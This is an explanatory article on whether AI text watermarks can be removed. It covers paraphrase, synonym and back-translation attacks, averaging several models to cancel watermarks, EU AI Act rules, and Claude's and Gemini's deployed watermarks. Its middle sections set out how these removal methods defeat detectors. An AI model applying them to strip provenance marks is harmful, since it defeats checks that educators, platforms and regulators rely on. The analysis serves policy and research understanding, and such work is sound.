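In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tried nine simple attacks on 100 texts per scheme, including translating a text into another language and back, swapping words, and paraphrasing with small models well behind the current generation. Two of the watermarks seemed hard to remove. The best attack removed the fixed green list from 23% of the texts and Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text from 14%. A third scheme, which hides a digital signature that anyone can check, failed every time under all nine attacks, because even a few small changes to the tokens destroy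 the signature.

The 23% figure is low mainly because Ng and colleagues define success as a z-score below zero, which about a third of the unwatermarked texts in their study would not achieve. The best paraphraser lowered the average z-score from 8.43 to 0.93. The highest score among its 100 paraphrases was 3.54, so a detector using this scheme's default cut-off of 6 would have missed them all.

The result for SynthID-Text has the same problem. Success required a score below 0.5, but unwatermarked texts averaged 0.501, so only about half of them would have passed. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the average score from 0.563 to 0.510, well within the range of unwatermarked texts, though it increased the number of grammatical errors about tenfold.

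The paraphrases that defeated the fixed green list had almost no grammatical errors. But Ng and colleagues measured quality by grammar, readability and similarity to the original, which are weak measures of how well a text answers its prompt. Their results are strong evidence that old and simple tools can defeat a detector at its normal setting, but weaker evidence that the text is still as good as before.

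Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks*, generate text without a watermark instead of repairing watermarked text. Their method averages the probabilities that several models give to each possible next word, then samples from the average. If each company uses its own key, one model's watermark may favour a word that another's disfavours, so the signals largely cancel out. They prove that the random part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N models, leaving a small error that depends on the strength of the watermarks.

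With three models of about 8 billion parameters each, the average lowered z-scores to below 2, from a range of 5 to 300. The detectors caught fewer than half of the texts when Wu and colleagues set them to allow 5% false positives. This detection rate, though low, can still be well above the 5% expected for texts with no watermark.

This attack requires more access than the 2023 attack because the attacker must see each model's probabilities as well as its answers. It also relies on several models of similar ability, which the definition of a strong watermark does not allow the attacker to have. When Wu and colleagues gave all three models the same watermark, the signal survived the averaging, so companies could counter the attack by using a shared watermark.

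## What the result has meant for watermarking law and practice

### What the researchers asked of policymakers

On 30 October 2023, ten days before the preprint appeared, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove" in AI outputs so that people can verify where they came from. Zhang and colleagues open the ICML version of their paper with this definition. The theorem doesn't contradict it, because a watermark can be difficult for most people to remove and still fail against a determined attacker. But a policymaker could easily read the definition to mean that watermarks would stop people from passing off machine-made content as their own. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

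Edelman and colleagues wrote that future regulations should rest on "realistic assessments" of what watermarks can achieve. They thought weak watermarks would still help against accidental or low-effort misuse, so they did not ask governments to give up on them. They also defended their decision to publish the attack, arguing that it would be of little use to criminals because it is slower than attacks designed for a particular scheme.

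"Watermarks in the Sand" also gives reasons to doubt that AI detectors that don't rely on watermarks will fill the gap. The ICML version cites research showing that several detectors were biased against people writing in English as a second language. It also cites OpenAI's advice to teachers that such tools do not work.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their outputs, including text and images, in a machine-readable format so that others can detect them as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave systems already on the market until 2 December. According to the law firm Faegre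 Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The qualification about feasibility matters because, if the theorem's assumptions hold, no company could comply with a law that required marks no attacker could remove. Article 50(2) instead measures a company's marks against what current methods can do.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

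For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, the code requires both an imperceptible watermark in the content and digitally signed metadata, a note attached to the file which records that AI made or altered it. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so compliance depends on the watermark alone, even though text has the least room to hide one. Very short texts are exempt. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, told the news site Euractiv that the drafters had discussed this threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

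Marks must survive ordinary processing, which the drafters took to include paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. This standard is demanding for text, since simple edits of this kind defeated text watermarks in the 2026 tests by Ng and colleagues.

Companies must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate attacks, including removal, but the code sets no numerical threshold. One test is whether the detector can tell that someone has tampered with a mark. This works for signed metadata, because changing a signed file invalidates the signature, but not for a watermark that has been removed, because the text then looks like text that never had one. The code also calls for measuring error rates after attacks, which would reveal such removals.

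Signatories promise not to sell or advertise tools designed to circumvent the marks. This may stop some companies from selling dedicated removal software, but the attack in the 2023 paper needs only one model that edits text and another that judges its quality, and both have many legitimate uses.

As an optional backup that needs no hidden signal, the code lets a company log its outputs and check whether a suspicious text matches one. Logging might catch some texts that have lost their watermarks, because the edited texts in the UCLA experiments all remained traceable. But the models that traced them only had to choose between two candidates. A company would have to search an enormous archive, containing many answers to the same homework question, without accusing people who happened to make similar points. A random walk long enough to mix fully would also defeat logging. The code does not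 accept logging as a substitute for the required marks, and it imposes privacy limits on companies that keep logs.

Nothing in the code shows that the theorem influenced these rules. The measures for providers cite no research papers. In one recital, signatories accept, "as acknowledged in scientific reports", that a single marking technique is usually not enough to meet all four of the Act's requirements, but the recital doesn't name the reports.

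The drafters' point also differs from the theorem. They propose combining techniques so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Combining watermarks would not get around the theorem, because several watermarks with several keys still amount to one watermarking scheme. If the detector looks for all of them, its false positive rate has to cover all of them, and a text that no longer depends on any of the keys will usually pass as unwatermarked.

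California's law is narrower. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson regrets that it requires watermarks only for audiovisual content. This exempts text, the one medium in which a watermark has no signed metadata to back it up.

### Text watermarks in use

Aaronson had hoped that California would solve a commercial problem he had met at OpenAI. He devised his watermark there in 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. The company's leaders decided against using it in ChatGPT, apparently mainly because they feared that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor without a watermark. OpenAI had been weighing that risk since before the theorem existed, and a law that applies to every company removes most of it.

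Google DeepMind deployed a similar scheme, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small tournament. It draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. The candidates compete in pairs until one remains, and the secret key and the preceding few tokens determine each candidate's score in each round. Like other watermarks that change only how words are drawn, the scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys. To check a finished text, the detector averages its tokens' scores. Watermarked text scores slightly higher than other text because the tournaments favor high-scoring tokens.

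In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of the same method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the purpose is to comply with the AI Act. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. By then, about 190 organisations had signed the code, including several other major AI developers.

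Anthropic acknowledges that people can get around the watermark "to some extent" by editing. The company says that light editing probably won't remove it completely but replacing every word will, and that it is then arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That is reasonable if a person does the rewriting, but in the 2023 attack another model does it, so the final text is still entirely machine-written.

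By early December, Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models, according to its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The detector was still in private preview. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some business customers could apply for access, but the general public could not use it.

The code allows this restriction for plain text because text watermarks are less reliable than others, but only until better methods become standard. Restricting access also denies most attackers feedback. The theorem shows that a secret key cannot protect a watermark indefinitely, but the UCLA results suggest that feedback makes an attack easier in practice.

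### The argument over Claude's watermark

Much of the public reaction to Anthropic's announcement concerned the quality of Claude's writing. Critics assumed that watermarking must sometimes make a model choose a worse word. Aaronson replies that a model's answer was always a random draw from a vast number of about equally good ones, so a watermark can influence the draw without making the answer worse. Google DeepMind had tested this by watermarking some of Gemini's responses to users, and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

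Aaronson considers removal the main technical drawback, but he welcomes Anthropic's decision, partly because fellow academics have been begging him for a way to tell whether students are cheating with AI. He also sees promise in "semantic" watermarks, which put the signal in the ideas of a text and should be harder to remove. Still, he cites the 2023 result as a reason to expect that "no LLM watermarking method will be completely foolproof". This is an accurate and modest reading of the theorem, since a watermark can be useful without being foolproof.

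The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects watermarks to do more good than harm. His main worry is that the worst offenders will remove the mark and then cite the detector's clean result in their defence. A university that trusts the detector might find it hard to act against such a student. Mowshowitz thinks this will be rare, because removing the mark takes effort and leaves the student with no innocent explanation if discovered. He points out that anyone can already run a text through Pangram, a commercial AI detector that doesn't use watermarks, and keep revising until it passes. He writes that almost nobody does this, and people get caught.

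That evidence would miss students who revised their essays until Pangram passed them, because they would not get caught. Mowshowitz's broader point is more convincing. Most people who misuse a chatbot want to save time, so even a small extra chore will deter some of them.

He also expects Pangram to recognise machine-written text after the watermark has gone. Aaronson, too, recommends Pangram to colleagues as a first line of defence, which suggests that trust in such detectors has grown since 2023. The drafters of the EU code, however, judged that these detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, and made them optional.

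A month before Anthropic's announcement, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) was more pessimistic in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. He argues that the signal is in the choice of words, so anyone can remove it by having even a fairly weak unwatermarked model reword the text. He expected companies to offer a free public detector, which would let people keep changing the text until it tested negative.

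Goedecke concludes that removal is easy, whereas the theorem shows only that it is possible. The tests by Ng and colleagues support him, but the UCLA attack, judged more strictly, failed more often than it succeeded. His "always" may also be too strong, since researchers are working on watermarks that don't depend on wording. His conclusion is narrower than the theorem, however, because he exempts images and video.

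He also objects that the Act's demand for interoperable marks would force companies to publish how their watermarks work, destroying the secrecy the marks rely on. This seems mistaken. Google DeepMind published the method behind SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and only the key has to stay secret. Under the code, companies can meet the requirement by passing queries to one another's detectors, without sharing keys.

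### Which uses survive

A watermark detector cannot show that a person wrote a text, as Anthropic itself says. The detector may miss AI-generated text because it came from another company's model, is too short, or has been paraphrased. The theorem implies that better engineering will not fully solve the problem of paraphrasing.

The reliability of a negative result from a watermark detector depends on how many people remove the watermark. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, 200 of which were written by a watermarked model, and the detector recognises 98% of unaltered machine-written essays and never flags a student's own work. If no student removes the watermark, the detector clears 804 essays, of which only four are machine-written. If half of the 200 students remove it, the detector clears 902 essays, of which 102, or about one in nine, are machine-written. Negative results are least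 reliable when the stakes are highest, because the students with the most to lose are also the most likely to remove the watermark.

People who run organised disinformation campaigns also have the time and money to remove a watermark, or can use a model that never had one. Signed metadata on AI-generated files is even easier to lose, since taking a screenshot or saving a file in another format can strip it.

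Signatures are more useful for authenticating genuine material. A news organisation or camera maker can sign a file with a private key, and anyone can then check who signed it and whether it has changed since. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Adobe, the BBC and several camera manufacturers have adopted the C2PA standard for such records. Passing off a fake as a signed BBC photograph would require forging a signature, which the theorem does not make any easier. Removing the signature from a real photograph would only make it less credible. But a signature shows only where a picture came from, not whether it is honest. Most genuine pictures are still unsigned, so viewers cannot treat every unsigned picture as a fake.

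A positive result from a watermark detector is still useful, because the theorem is about removing watermarks, not adding them to text the model didn't write. If the detector has a low false positive rate, a strong signal in a long passage is good evidence that the model chose many of the words. It is weaker evidence of cheating, because Claude also chooses every word of a translation. An essay that a student wrote in Polish and had Claude translate into English would be as thoroughly watermarked as one Claude wrote entirely. A university would have to decide whether it objects to both uses.

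Watermarks can also still catch people who carelessly copy and paste AI text, and help AI companies keep machine-written text out of their training data. Even without attackers, this filtering is difficult in practice because Anthropic's key detects only Claude's text, so a company also needs access to its rivals' detectors. The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together in some form by 2 February 2027. But where companies restrict access to text detectors, the code guarantees access only to expert users with a legitimate need, and its examples of such users do not include rival AI developers.
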